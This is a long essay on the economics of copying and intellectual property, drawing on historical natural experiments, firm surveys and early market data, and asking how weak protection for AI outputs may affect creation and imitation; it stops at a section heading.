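Most of these conditions fail for people who use AI tools anonymously. There are too many such users to know each other, and someone who loses the respect of a forum can open a new account. Some copying is easy to spot, such as an identical picture on two websites, but few outsiders can see the code inside a company's software. Two users may also get similar results from similar prompts without either copying the other, like the four comedians and the wall.

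AI outputs take little effort to create, as the theory requires, but perhaps too little for people to defend them against copying. Comedians defend a routine because they may have spent months perfecting it. Few people would organize a boycott over a copied picture that took ten minutes to make, and other artists may not accept that the person who typed the prompt deserves any credit.

The conditions hold better for professionals who use AI under their own names. Game designers, illustrators and programmers often belong to communities where clients and colleagues know their work, and the Interlude case suggests that an online forum can enforce a norm against someone with a reputation to protect. Such a community could reasonably demand credit for a distinctive design, whether or not AI helped make it. It would have little power over someone who copies the design, sells to the general public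 and doesn't need the community's approval, just as chefs have little power over chain restaurants.

### A handful of competing laboratories

The companies that train frontier models easily meet the condition of being a small group with known members. They also have reputations that matter to customers, investors and the researchers they want to hire. But unlike comedians, they don't depend on each other for work, and their customers, like most people in a comedy club, may care little about who had an idea first.

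Copying is also much harder to see in AI than in restaurants. A diner can photograph a copied dish, but a company can train a model on the answers of a rival's model inside its own data center. The rival may notice unusual traffic or a suspicious resemblance, but would often struggle to prove copying to anyone else.

The biggest obstacle to a norm against copying is how much money copying can save. Suppose copying saves a laboratory $500 million and others have a 20% chance of finding out. The norm would deter the laboratory only if it expected exposure to cost more than $2.5 billion. Bad publicity alone would rarely cost that much.

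Laboratories could try to raise the penalty for copying by jointly refusing to deal with a copier, as comedians sometimes do. American companies would risk breaking antitrust law with a boycott like the Fashion Originators' Guild's. Each laboratory can still decide on its own to stop serving a customer that breaks its terms.

A norm of giving credit seems more realistic than a norm against copying. Fauchart and von Hippel note that scientists share the chefs' rules about giving credit and keeping confidences, but probably not the rule against exact copying, since repeating an experiment is a normal way to check it. Many AI researchers come from that scientific culture. Credit can reward the researcher who had the idea, but it does not repay the company that bought the computers. A company that cannot stop rivals from copying may try to protect its know-how by restricting what employees can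 do when they leave. This is one way Dreyfuss's concern about workers could apply to AI.

Large banks may be a better comparison for these laboratories than chefs are. Raustiala and Sprigman describe how banks invented many new kinds of securities when patents were mostly unavailable and rivals could copy quickly. The first bank to offer a new security typically kept a dominant share of the market for that security for several years. A 1998 court decision opened the way to patents on business methods, but government figures showed no significant rise in the industry's research spending afterwards.

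They tentatively suggest that big banks could profit from an idea everyone else was free to use because they already had expertise, market power and long relationships with clients. A small bank with a good idea often did better to share it with a large one or sell it. A large AI company with many established customers may have a similar advantage, although a new security probably costs far less to design than a frontier model does to train.

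## Historical changes in protection and laboratory experiments

Bank research spending barely changed after the 1998 court decision on business-method patents, but nobody knows what the banks would have spent if the court had ruled the other way. None of the case studies can show what would have happened under different rules. Designers, chefs and comedians produce plenty of new work even though others can freely copy it, but they might produce more, or less, with exclusive rights.

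Economists try to fill the gap with natural experiments, in which an outside event changes the law in one place but not in a similar place, which serves as a comparison group. Suppose a country adopts copyright and its publishers go from 100 new novels a year to 150, while publishers in a neighboring country without copyright go from 100 to 130. The neighbor's growth suggests that 30 of the 50 extra novels would have appeared anyway, so the estimated effect of copyright is 20 novels a year.

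That estimate assumes that the two countries would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The assumption fails if the first country adopted copyright because its publishers were already booming, so researchers look for laws that changed because of a war or a political accident. There were many such changes in the nineteenth century, according to Moser's *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, because industries did not yet lobby much and countries often chose patent laws that followed their rulers' allegiances.

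A change in the law may affect actual copying less than expected. American law left most foreign books unprotected for much of the nineteenth century, but Raustiala and Sprigman describe how American publishers often paid foreign authors anyway and respected the first publisher's claim to a book.

### Copyright and Italian opera

The clearest evidence that protection can increase new work comes from opera. Napoleon's invasion of northern Italy led Lombardy and Venetia to adopt copyright in 1801, while six other Italian states had none for at least another 25 years. *Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) compares opera production in the two groups.

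An earlier draft covered 2,598 operas that premiered between 1770 and 1900. According to Sprigman's review for Jotwell, states averaged 1.41 new operas each per year before 1801. Output then rose by about 150% in Lombardy and Venetia, compared with about 54% in the states without copyright. The number of operas popular in their day rose 4.6-fold, and the number with a full-length recording still on sale at Amazon in 2014 rose tenfold.

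Some states later extended copyright from ten to forty years after the composer's death, but this made no clear difference to the number or quality of operas. In the published version, Giorcelli and Moser found no benefit from any extension beyond the composer's life.

Composers also moved to states that had copyright. Between 1801 and 1821, 43 composers born outside Lombardy premiered an opera there and 13 born outside Venetia premiered one there, while all the other states together attracted 5. This suggests that composers valued copyright, but it also complicates the comparison between states. If a composer leaves Naples for Milan and writes the same opera there, Lombardy gains one opera and Naples loses one, so the gap between them grows by two although Italy has no more operas. Some of the measured effect is probably relocation, and a country that adopts copyright when its neighbors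 already have it would likely gain less.

French rule brought other reforms besides copyright, and only two states received the early law. But much of the rest of Italy also came under French control within a few years, which makes it less likely that French rule in general explains the difference. Sprigman's main worry was that clerks in some states might have missed more premieres than clerks in others, which would skew the comparison.

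Opera is also expensive, since it takes months to compose and requires paying for singers, musicians, sets and a hall. Sprigman thinks it is the kind of work that needs protection from copying, and doubts that the result applies to pop songs.

### Inventions at the world's fairs

Researchers usually count inventions by counting patents, which makes unpatented inventions hard to study. Moser (2003), in *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, instead used the catalogs of two world's fairs, held at London's Crystal Palace in 1851 and in Philadelphia in 1876. Committees chose the exhibits for novelty and usefulness, whether or not they were patented, and turned away more than two-thirds of applicants. Moser's main sample has about 18,000 exhibits from northern Europe.

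Switzerland and Denmark had no real patent protection in 1851. Switzerland sent 110 exhibits per million inhabitants to that year's Great Exhibition in London, second only to Belgium's 117, and won more than twice the average number of prizes per head. Denmark sent 37 per million, about the median. Moser found no evidence that patent laws raised the number of innovations.

This evidence is weaker than it may sound. The 18,000 exhibits come from only 22 combinations of country and year, and only four of those lacked patents. In the simplest comparison, countries with no patents or short patent terms sent fewer exhibits. The difference faded once Moser accounted for population, but the countries without patents were all small, so the data can't easily separate the effect of having no patents from that of being small. These countries could also freely copy foreign inventions, and there would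 be fewer of those to copy if no country had patents.

The evidence on what people invented is stronger. Scientific instruments, including watches, made up about a quarter of the Swiss and Danish exhibits in 1851, compared with 8% of Britain's. Instruments were easy to protect by secrecy. Twelve German experts tried and failed to reconstruct a Swiss maker's watch springs, and some Geneva watchmakers kept everyone out of their workrooms, even the people who brought them work. Machinery was much easier to take apart and copy, and countries without patents exhibited less of it.

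The Dutch case is closer to an experiment, because the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869 after free traders won a political victory. Food processing, another field that suited secrecy, grew from 11% of Dutch exhibits at the 1851 fair to more than a third at the 1876 fair. Abolition probably explains only part of this growth, because food also grew from about 4% to nearly 16% of exhibits in countries that had patents, and the Dutch had patents for 18 of the 25 years between the fairs.

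Moser concludes that chemists turned to patents because secrecy had stopped working. In the middle of the nineteenth century, chemists could rarely work out how a rival had made a dye, and none of the American chemical exhibits in 1851 had a patent. Chemical analysis then improved, helped by the publication of the periodic table in 1869, and by 1893 inventors had patented 19% of American chemical exhibits. The share for manufacturing machinery stayed between 44% and 49% throughout, so inventors in general had not become keener on patents.

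Donges and Selgert (2021) later found that German territories sent significantly more exhibits to world's fairs after they adopted Prussia's patent law. Prussia was known for refusing most patent applications, and Donges and Selgert attribute the increase to more competition and a freer spread of knowledge. The result therefore fits the view that granting patents more sparingly can encourage invention, though it might at first seem to contradict Moser.

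Rose breeding is harder for the usual theory to explain. A new variety takes up to 12 years to develop, fewer than one seedling in 1,000 succeeds commercially, and a competitor can reproduce a successful variety from a stolen cutting. Congress allowed patents on such plants in 1930, but Moser reports that American breeders then registered fewer new roses and patented less than a fifth of them. Most of today's commercially successful roses descend from varieties that public-sector scientists bred before the law. This is a before-and-after comparison within one country, so the Depression and the war may have hidden some benefit from the patents. Still, one would expect some sign of a benefit if patents had been essential to rose breeding.

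### Recorded music after Napster

Napster, a file-sharing service launched in 1999, weakened copyright in practice without any change in the statute. *How Digitization Has Created a Golden Age of Music, Movies, Books* (Waldfogel, 2017) reports that American recorded music revenue then fell by more than half, and that most researchers blame unpaid copying for most of the loss. The number of new songs kept growing, from about 50,000 in 1988 to almost 350,000 in 2007 in one database.

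More songs could mean more bad songs, so quality needs measuring too. Waldfogel (2012), in *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, found no fall in quality after Napster on any of three measures. The first counted how many albums from each year appeared on critics' retrospective lists of the best music. The other two used sales and radio play to see how well each year's music lasted, adjusting for the listeners all music loses as it ages, and both suggested a rise in quality.

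The rival explanation is that releasing an album, which used to cost about $1 million, became very cheap over the same period. There is no comparison group of countries where costs fell but copying did not increase, so the music figures cannot isolate the effect of copying.

Books, films and television offer a rough comparison with music. They also became cheaper to make and distribute, and the number of new works rose sharply in all three, but their revenue did not collapse as music's did. So lower costs probably caused the growth in new music, and piracy did not prevent it. That growth might have been even faster if listeners had kept paying.

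Cheap production can raise quality because hits are hard to predict. When an album cost $1 million, labels released only the ones they had high hopes for. Once production became cheaper, artists could release the others too. Most of these failed, as most albums always had, but a few became hits that no label would have paid for. Something similar happened in publishing, where more than a tenth of the titles on *USA Today*'s weekly bestseller lists in 2012 were originally self-published.

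Listeners seem to have benefited more from this than musicians. Waldfogel (2022) found in *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* that creative workers' total earnings were rising while average earnings per worker were falling. The average may have fallen partly because many newcomers earn very little, rather than because established artists earn less.

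### Europe's database right

In 1996 the European Union created an exclusive right for databases. A database maker who has invested substantially in collecting, checking or presenting the data can stop others from taking a substantial part of it for 15 years, even if no creativity was involved. The United States has no such right, and effort alone does not earn copyright there, so anyone may copy the facts in a database unless a contract forbids it.

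The European Commission intended the EU's database right to help Europe catch up with the American database industry. In its first evaluation, published in 2005, the Commission concluded that the right had no proven effect on production. A commercial directory listed 3,092 databases from the EU in 1998, when most member states had recently put the right into law, 4,085 in 2001, and 3,095 in 2004. Between 2002 and 2004, western Europe's share of the world total fell from 33% to 24%, while North America's rose from 62% to 72%. A second evaluation, in 2018, also found no evidence that the right had stimulated investment.

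A count of directory entries is a crude measure because it counts small and large databases equally. The technology crash of the early 2000s and Europe's smaller markets may also have held production back, and the number might have fallen further without the right. Even so, the Commission had proposed the law and had good reason to look for evidence that it had worked.

The European publishers who responded to the first evaluation strongly supported the right, and the Commission kept it. This fits Bessen and Maskin's prediction that firms will want to keep an exclusive right once they have it, whether or not it helps their industry.

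The database right may be the nearest precedent for a special right in AI outputs, because it rewards investment rather than human authorship. The European experience should discourage a government that wants to attract AI investment with such a right. Database companies could already earn money by selling access under contract, and many AI companies do the same.

### What protection does to later work

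The studies so far count new works. Several others show what happens to people who want to build on existing works, usually by looking at cases where a government or company unexpectedly opened up protected material.

In *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2021), Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser studied German science books during the Second World War. From 1943, the US government let American publishers reprint books whose copyrights belonged to Germans. Biasi and Moser compared later citations to these books with those to similar books from neutral Switzerland, whose copyrights remained in force. Citations to the reprinted books rose sharply, and each 10% cut in price was associated with a 43% increase in citations. Cheaper copies reached less wealthy libraries, and citations grew most in places that had gained access to the books. New PhDs and patents in the relevant fields also increased.

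In a similar case for patents, described by Moser, the US government seized German-owned patents during the First World War and from 1919 licensed them to American firms without the owners' consent. American inventors then patented about 20% more in the 336 affected chemical technologies than expected from the trend in 7,248 other chemical technologies.

In both cases, the books and inventions already existed, so opening them by surprise could only help later users. It was too late for anyone to decide not to create them. If German publishers had expected to lose their rights, they might have published fewer books. The patent case offers some evidence on how creators respond to losing rights. Researchers later found that the German inventors patented 28% more in the fields where the United States had licensed their work to others. Some of this was defensive patenting of minor ideas, but high-value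 patents also rose by 17%. More competition may have pushed them to invent, though they could reasonably have seen the seizure as a one-time wartime event.

Sewing machines show how exclusive rights can hold back outsiders. In 1846 Elias Howe patented a design broad enough to cover most machines worth selling, and he collected $25 on each one. In 1856 Howe and three manufacturers combined their patents in a pool, which charged members $5 per machine and outsiders $15. American sewing machine patenting and the rate at which machines became faster both declined while the pool lasted, then recovered after it ended in 1877. Patenting did not decline in the same way in Britain, which had no pool. Outside firms also worked on an inferior kind of machine that the pool's patents did not cover.

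The best-known evidence on follow-on work comes from human genes. Around 2000, the private company Celera raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence the human genome. Celera sold access to its data and restricted redistribution, but the restrictions on each gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, within about two years. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had held with genes that were public from the start. Celera's genes later had about 20% to 30% less scientific research and less development of products such as diagnostic tests.

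Celera's genes might have been less interesting in the first place, so Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. The gap didn't close quickly, possibly because researchers who had started on other genes kept working on those.

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams (2019) got a different answer for patents. On average, gene patents had no important effect on later research or product development. Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which meant that whether a gene got a patent depended partly on who examined the application.

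The difference may come from what each kind of protection let people see. A patent application publishes the gene's sequence, and many academic scientists ignore patents in their daily work. Celera's customers, by contrast, had to agree to terms before they could use the data. If so, restricting access to information harms follow-on work more than letting people read it and limiting what they may sell.

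If a policy removes exclusive rights, inventors may respond by hiding their work. Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès, the French inventor of margarine, explained the process to two Dutch firms, believing that his French patent was protection enough. The Netherlands had no patent law at the time, so the firms used the process for free. One of them later made a better-tasting margarine and kept the method secret. Its rival still couldn't reproduce it in 1905, long after a patent would have expired. In seventeenth-century Bologna, silk weavers hanged Ugolino Menzani for telling Venetians about a new silk-twisting machine.

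### Laboratory experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can randomly assign people to play a game with or without exclusive rights. Random assignment removes most doubts about whether the two groups were alike, but the games are much simpler than any real industry.

In *Intellectual Property Rights Hinder Sequential Innovation*, Brüggemann, Crosetto and colleagues (2016) had people build words in a game similar to Scrabble. Players could make a new word or extend an existing one, much as an inventor improves an earlier product. In some groups, the owner of a word could charge others a license fee for extending it. Those groups produced fewer and simpler words and earned less in total. Players tried to avoid the fees by starting new words, even when extending someone else's would have earned them more. Letting players talk to each other did not solve the problem.

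In *Patents and the Regress of Useful Arts* (2009), Andrew Torrance and Bill Tomlinson used a computer simulation in which people could make, sell and license inventions and sue each other over them. Some played with patents, some could choose between patents and open sharing, and some played with no protection. The players without protection innovated significantly more than those who could choose (p < 0.05). They were also more productive (p < 0.001) and produced a greater total benefit to everyone (p < 0.002). The players who could choose did not differ significantly from those with patents alone.

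In *Innovation Heuristics*, Stefan Bechtold, Christopher Buccafusco and Christopher Sprigman (2016) ran four experiments on how people decide whether to borrow. Participants could pay to build on an existing solution or try to find their own way around it. Economic theory predicts that people will pick the cheaper option. Participants responded only mildly to costs, and their beliefs and preferences also strongly influenced their choices. A license fee may therefore be a poor way to steer people toward the most useful kind of work, because some will insist on doing it themselves and others will borrow when they shouldn't.

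The results of the word game and the patent simulation both favor free copying, but the design of both experiments made this likely. Players did not have to raise millions of dollars before starting. They had also already agreed to take part, so the rules could not discourage them from entering the industry, which is the main danger in Arrow's account. A new word takes a minute to think of, so a player loses very little when someone copies it.

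The experiments also last only an afternoon, so players can't build up a brand, keep a method secret for thirty years, or lose the respect of colleagues whose help they need. Most of these omissions make free copying look worse than it is, while the tiny creation costs make it look better. The experiments are most convincing on the narrower point that license fees discourage people from building on each other's work even when everyone would gain from it. Bessen and Maskin reached a similar conclusion from theory.

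### Which results apply to AI outputs

The findings conflict less once we sort them by how much the work cost to create, how easily its maker could keep it secret, and how much it depended on earlier work. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Work | Cost of creation | Secrecy | Dependence on earlier work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian opera | High | Hard | Low | Basic copyright increased output; long extensions did not |
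| Swiss and Danish instruments | Moderate | Easy | Moderate | Invention continued without patents |
| Roses | High | Hard | High | No visible gain from patents |
| Recorded music after Napster | Low and falling | Hard | Moderate | Output grew and quality held up |
| Databases | Often high | Fairly easy | Low | No visible gain from the European right |
| German science books | Already spent | Hard | High in later research | Reprinting increased later research |
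| Celera's gene data | Already spent | Easy | High in later research | Restrictions reduced later research |

Protection clearly increased new work only in opera, where works were expensive to create and secrecy could not prevent copying. Roses had both features too, but much of the important breeding was public work that did not depend on sales. Where people built heavily on earlier work, protection usually did harm or made no difference.

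A single AI picture, song or article is most like recorded music after Napster, because it costs little to make and its maker can't sell it without revealing it. The evidence from music suggests that people will keep producing such works in large numbers and that the best of them need not get worse. But file sharing only weakened copyright, so this evidence is a weaker guide to a market with no protection. Court rulings on AI art may eventually provide a more direct natural experiment.

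AI-written software is more like the Swiss instruments if its owner runs it on private servers and sells only the service. It also builds heavily on earlier code, so the evidence on follow-on work applies to it. Weak protection probably does little to reduce how much of this software is written, but it gives companies a reason to hide code they might otherwise have published, which leaves other programmers with less to learn from.

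An AI-designed drug is closer to opera. The design may be cheap, but somebody has to pay for clinical trials, and chemists can analyze the pill once it is on sale. A lack of protection seems more likely to stop a useful drug from reaching anyone than to stop any other output considered here.

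## Surveys of firms: the cost of copying and how innovators earn

Economists who study existing companies can ask them which inventions are easy to copy, whereas Moser had to infer this from old exhibition catalogs. In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first study to measure what copying costs. It covered 48 new products from American makers of chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery.

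### What it costs to copy a product

According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the three economists picked firms more or less at random from the major firms in the northeastern United States, then picked products that those firms had recently introduced. They compared what the innovator had spent with what a rival would have to spend on a legal imitation. The rival's cost included research, design, a prototype or pilot plant, factory equipment, and the start of production and marketing. If the product was patented, it also included inventing around the patent, which means getting the same result in a way the patent does not cover. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14.

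On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long, whereas copying is nearly free in Arrow's account. But the cost varied widely, and for about half of the products it was below 40% or above 90% of the cost of the original. For about one in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that no patent revealed.

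The average is high partly because a rival has to pay for a factory and a sales campaign even when it copies the product. Suppose the innovator spent $40 million of its $100 million on equipment and the launch, and the rival has to spend the same amount. The rival then spends $25 million on research and design, 42% of the innovator's $60 million. A product that needs no factory should therefore be cheaper to copy than the average suggests.

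Firms estimated that a patent had raised the cost of imitating the median patented product by only 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, 10% for chemicals and 7% for electronics and machinery. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. In about half of the cases, firms thought the patent had delayed the first imitator by less than a few months, but in about 15% they thought it had done so by four years or more.

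The firms said they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patents. Most of these were drugs, and when drugs are excluded, the share falls below a quarter. Mansfield warns that such answers should be treated with caution, but firms that value their patents have more reason to exaggerate their importance than to play it down. In a later survey of 100 firms, makers of office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles said that patents had not been essential to any of their inventions from 1981 to 1983.

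### How managers say they protect their profits

If patents matter so little outside the drug industry, firms must have other ways to earn from their inventions. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports the results of the Yale survey, which was sent out in 1983 and covered 650 research managers in 130 lines of manufacturing. The managers rated how well each method protected new products in their industry, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

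*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on the Carnegie Mellon survey, which 1,478 American manufacturing laboratories answered in 1994. The researchers asked for the share of a firm's recent innovations for which each method of protection had been effective. The table gives the averages for new products.

| Method | Yale, score from 1 to 7 | Carnegie Mellon, share of new products |
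|---|---|---|
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 43% |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 53% |
| Cutting costs through production experience | 5.1 | not asked |
| Manufacturing facilities and know-how | not asked | 46% |
| Patents to prevent copying | 4.3 | 35% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 51% |

For new production processes, which outsiders rarely see, secrecy beat patents in both surveys.

Drugs were again the main exception. Managers in the Yale survey gave patents on new drugs a score of 6.5. Of the eighteen industries with the most replies, drugs was the only one in which most managers rated product patents above every other method. Levin and colleagues think patents work well in chemistry because it is much easier to check whether two molecules are identical than to prove that parts of two complicated machines work in substantially the same way. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, patents protected about 50% of new drugs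 and 55% of new medical equipment, but drug companies rated secrecy and lead time about as highly as patents.

In most other industries, the main weakness of patents was that competitors could legally invent around them. Firms also worried about how much a patent application reveals. They often patented anyway. Of the firms that gave reasons for patenting a product, 82% wanted to stop rivals from patenting related inventions. In electronics, companies also use patents to negotiate access to each other's technology. A company whose AI system makes an unpatentable invention loses this bargaining power as well as protection from copying.

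Secrecy seems to have become much more important between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 matching industries and found that secrecy ranked among the top two methods for protecting new products in none of them in the Yale survey, but in 24 of them in the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey. They could not explain the change. The two surveys used different wording, but this probably did not raise secrecy's ratings, because Japanese managers who answered the Carnegie Mellon questions rated secrecy the least effective of the major methods.

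Levin and colleagues also asked what imitation costs. In just over half of the industries, the median manager thought a rival could duplicate a typical unpatented product for no more than half of the innovator's research budget. In about two-thirds, the median manager thought a rival could do it within a year. Patents added about 40 percentage points to the imitation cost of drugs, 25 to 30 points for chemicals and 7 to 15 for electronics. These figures roughly match those of the 1981 study, although Levin and colleagues quote its chemicals figure as 20 points, twice what Mansfield gives.

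How much managers valued lead time was almost unrelated to how long copying took. Levin and colleagues suggest that being first can be profitable even when copying is quick and cheap. An early start therefore seems to bring in income even after copies arrive (A in the break-even condition).

Both surveys covered only manufacturers, so they provide little evidence about publishers or companies that sell only software. The Yale survey also left out firms that weren't publicly traded. Levin and colleagues point out that small new firms may need patents more, because they often can't afford a large sales and service operation. The Carnegie Mellon percentages count a minor improvement the same as a bestseller, so patents that protect only one product in ten could still protect most of a firm's profit.

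### Who profits when copying is easy

Sales and service scored highest for new products in the Yale survey. Teece argues in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, that an inventor who has neither often loses to a follower. An invention earns money only if somebody can also make, sell and maintain it. When rivals can easily copy the invention, whoever owns the scarce complementary assets needed for these tasks can take most of the profit.

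Suppose a new medical device could earn $100 million a year, but only with a national network of technicians to service it. If four companies can make the device and only one other company has a network, the four will compete to work with that company, which can keep nearly all of the $100 million. If only one company can make the device and four others have networks, the device maker can keep nearly all of it.

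Teece's main example is the CT scanner, which the British company EMI introduced in the United States in 1973. It was a great advance in radiology, but it was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, and hospitals needed more training and support to use it than EMI could provide. General Electric and another American company, Technicare, already sold medical equipment and had good reputations for service. They could take EMI's scanner apart, copy its essential features and improve on them.

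By 1978 EMI had lost its lead in CT scanners. In 1979 its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the scanner, and the collapse of the scanner business drove EMI into a takeover by another British company. General Electric later acquired what remained of the scanner business. EMI still received royalties because courts upheld some of its patent claims. It was also unlucky that new American rules in 1977 required official approval for such expensive equipment, which sharply reduced the market.

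An inventor faces less risk if the complementary asset is easy to find. Many factories can make running shoes, for example, so the inventor of a new shoe can hire one. A specialized asset is riskier to obtain by contract, because its owner may refuse to invest in something that has no other use, or may learn enough from the inventor to become a competitor. Teece therefore advises innovators to own the most important specialized assets. But a small company may not have the money to acquire them, and it has little time to do so when copying is fast.

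Teece chose cases that illustrate the argument and did not count how often inventors lose. Knowing who won also makes it easier to say which asset was decisive. But the surveys offer some broader support. Cohen and colleagues found that industries that relied on sales, service and manufacturing strengths also tended to rely on lead time, which suggests that an early start is worth more to a firm with those strengths. If Teece is right, free copying discourages a start-up much more than an established company that already has customers.

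### New securities and the banks that invent them

Finance is a good test of this argument because new securities are easy to copy. Raustiala and Sprigman note that almost all the details of a new public security become known once the bank files them with the US regulator. In *Financial innovation and first-mover advantages*, Tufano (1989) studied 58 financial innovations and found that the innovating banks kept larger market shares than their rivals without charging more, so they must have gained from more business or lower costs.

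Herrera and Schroth (2011), in *Advantageous Innovation and Imitation in the Underwriting Market for Corporate Securities*, looked for the source of the advantage by examining 50 new types of security that companies issued between 1985 and 2004. Rivals imitated 18 of them, typically after only two issues, yet the innovating bank had an average market share of 57%.

One of these securities was a preferred share that turned into an ordinary share after three years, with a cap on the investor's gain. Any bank could read the terms and offer something similar. But a bank had to choose a suitable cap and dividend for each company that issued the shares, and the innovator had more experience doing this.

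The fees fit this explanation. For the first issue of an original design, the innovator charged about 10% to 15% more than an imitator would. Imitators caught up after 9 to 12 issues, but for the tenth design in a series of related securities they caught up in fewer than two. Tufano had found no such difference, but Herrera and Schroth accounted for how many issues had come before and how original the design was. Schroth (2003) had also found that customers preferred the innovator's version at first and that this preference faded.

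Raustiala and Sprigman's suggestion that large banks gain most is less clearly supported. Herrera and Schroth found that past relationships had very little effect on fees compared with expertise. They also point out that loyal clients can make imitating more profitable than innovating, since a bank could let a rival pay for development and then sell a copy to its own clients. This fits Teece's argument that the owner of the complementary asset profits no matter who has the idea.

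All the banks in Herrera and Schroth's study were large, so the study can't show how a small bank would have done. Josh Lerner, of Harvard Business School, found that smaller firms were often overrepresented among financial innovators. Small firms may invent more for their size while large ones earn more from the results, but these studies don't establish that.

### What AI has changed

These economists collected their data long before AI could write software. In October 2026, 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* described hobbyists who were using AI to recover the source code of commercial games. Programmers write source code in readable text, but buyers usually get only machine code, which is very hard for people to follow. Teams of volunteers used to spend years on a single game. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because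 AI had destroyed the communal side of the work. AI-written versions of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs had also appeared. Most of their features worked, but their status under copyright law was unclear.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that games suit AI agents because software can check the result against the original. An agent writes source code for a small part of the game, turns it into machine code and compares that with the original. If they differ, it changes its code and tries again. It can do this thousands of times without a person judging the result.

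The old estimates of imitation cost are therefore a poor guide to software of this kind. But AI also makes new software cheaper to create, so the ratio of copying cost to creation cost matters more than copying cost alone. Suppose a program used to cost $10 million to create and $6.5 million to copy, a ratio of 0.65. If AI cuts both costs by 90%, the ratio doesn't change. If it cuts the creation cost to $3 million and the copying cost to $100,000, the ratio falls to about 0.03. The second result seems more likely for games and office programs, because a copier can test every attempt against a finished product, while the original developer had to find out what customers wanted.

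Most products are harder to check. A copy of a spreadsheet program may handle ordinary files well but make mistakes with a bank's complicated old ones, and the copier will discover this only by testing such files. If a program runs only on its owner's servers, outsiders never get the machine code, so they can't make the same comparison, though they can still study the program's answers or use them for distillation. AI may help a rival design a machine, but the rival still has to build a factory. The older estimates probably remain more useful for drugs and machinery, because much of the imitation cost comes from testing, equipment and production.

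A working copy of an office program also lacks the original's customers, their stored documents and its support staff. A large company will want to know who will fix security flaws in five years. Raustiala and Sprigman describe a similar advantage for the legal database Westlaw, which law students can use for free. Many lawyers have spent years learning to use it, so a rival with the same court decisions and lower prices would struggle to win them over. Other products keep their users because friends and colleagues use them too. Google+ resembled Facebook and arguably improved on it, but people stayed on Facebook because their friends were there.

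AI may weaken some of these advantages. An agent can convert old files, operate an unfamiliar program for its user and answer many support questions, so customers should find it easier to switch. Private data and a record of reliable service are harder to reproduce. The number of copiers also matters. Managers in the Yale survey typically thought that six to ten firms could duplicate an ordinary new product. If thousands of people with an AI subscription can duplicate it, competition will probably push the price much closer to the cost of making a copy.

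A large software company could also copy a small developer's app within days and add it to a package that millions of people already use. The developer could copy one of the large company's programs just as easily, but would still have to persuade those people to switch.

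## Market data: what happens to AI outputs that can be copied

AI-generated images and novels have now been on sale long enough for economists to study them directly instead of drawing analogies from fashion or opera. The ideal test would compare two markets that differed only in whether the law protected AI outputs. The closest attempts look at freelance prices after a court ruling and at copyright registrations in two countries. Two larger studies, of stock images and self-published novels, show what people made and sold while AI outputs had weak protection.

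### Prices after the Thaler ruling

The district court's 2023 ruling against Thaler gave buyers of AI art a reason to pay less. *AI art in the gig economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025) examines the ruling's effect on online labor markets. Yang and Zhang report that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after the ruling.

If the ruling caused the whole fall, buyers had been paying nearly a third of the price for the power to stop others from copying, and they kept paying the rest without that power. That is plausible for logos and book covers, which clients usually want to keep to themselves. The freelance marketplace Fiverr seems to have thought ownership mattered to buyers. Its chief executive, Micha Kaufman, welcomed the ruling and promised clients "authentic copyrightable services because you're always dealing with humans". The promise goes too far, because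 in the U.S. Copyright Office's view, a human freelancer who only types prompts gets no copyright in the result.

But AI tools were also pushing prices down. *Who is AI replacing?* (2025), a study of online freelancing platforms, found that image generators reduced the number of job posts for image creation by 17%. Clients who can make a picture themselves will offer a freelancer less for one. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a freelancer in Bangladesh described an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars, and said designers now charge one to three dollars, a drop of at least 40%. The freelancer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then template sites such as Canva, and AI. Another freelancer's client justified a low offer by saying that AI could do the job too. Copyright plays no part in these accounts.

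Comparing AI art with hand-drawn art on the same platforms would remove some of these influences, such as a general fall in demand for illustration, but not all of them. Better image generators compete most directly with people who sell generated pictures, so AI art could lose value faster than drawings even if no court had ruled. The Copyright Office had also refused to register Thaler's picture before the ruling, so any effect on prices probably came from buyers learning about a rule the Office was already applying.

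A lower price also doesn't have to mean less creation. Suppose freelancers sell 1,000 AI illustrations a month at $50 each, and the price falls by 32% to $34. A freelancer who spends $10 of time and fees on each picture now earns $24 instead of $40 and still has reason to continue, while one who spends $40 will stop. If the price fell because better tools had brought in more sellers, the number sold might have doubled to 2,000. Buyers would then be spending $68,000 a month, up from $50,000.

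Some creators will also switch methods instead of stopping. In the worked example based on Yang and Zhang's model, suppose the ruling cuts φ, the protection of AI outputs relative to human works, from 1 to 0.68. Everyone still makes something, but the most skilled fifth of creators go back to working by hand, and the number of good works per creator rises from 0.44 to 0.50.

### American and Canadian registrations

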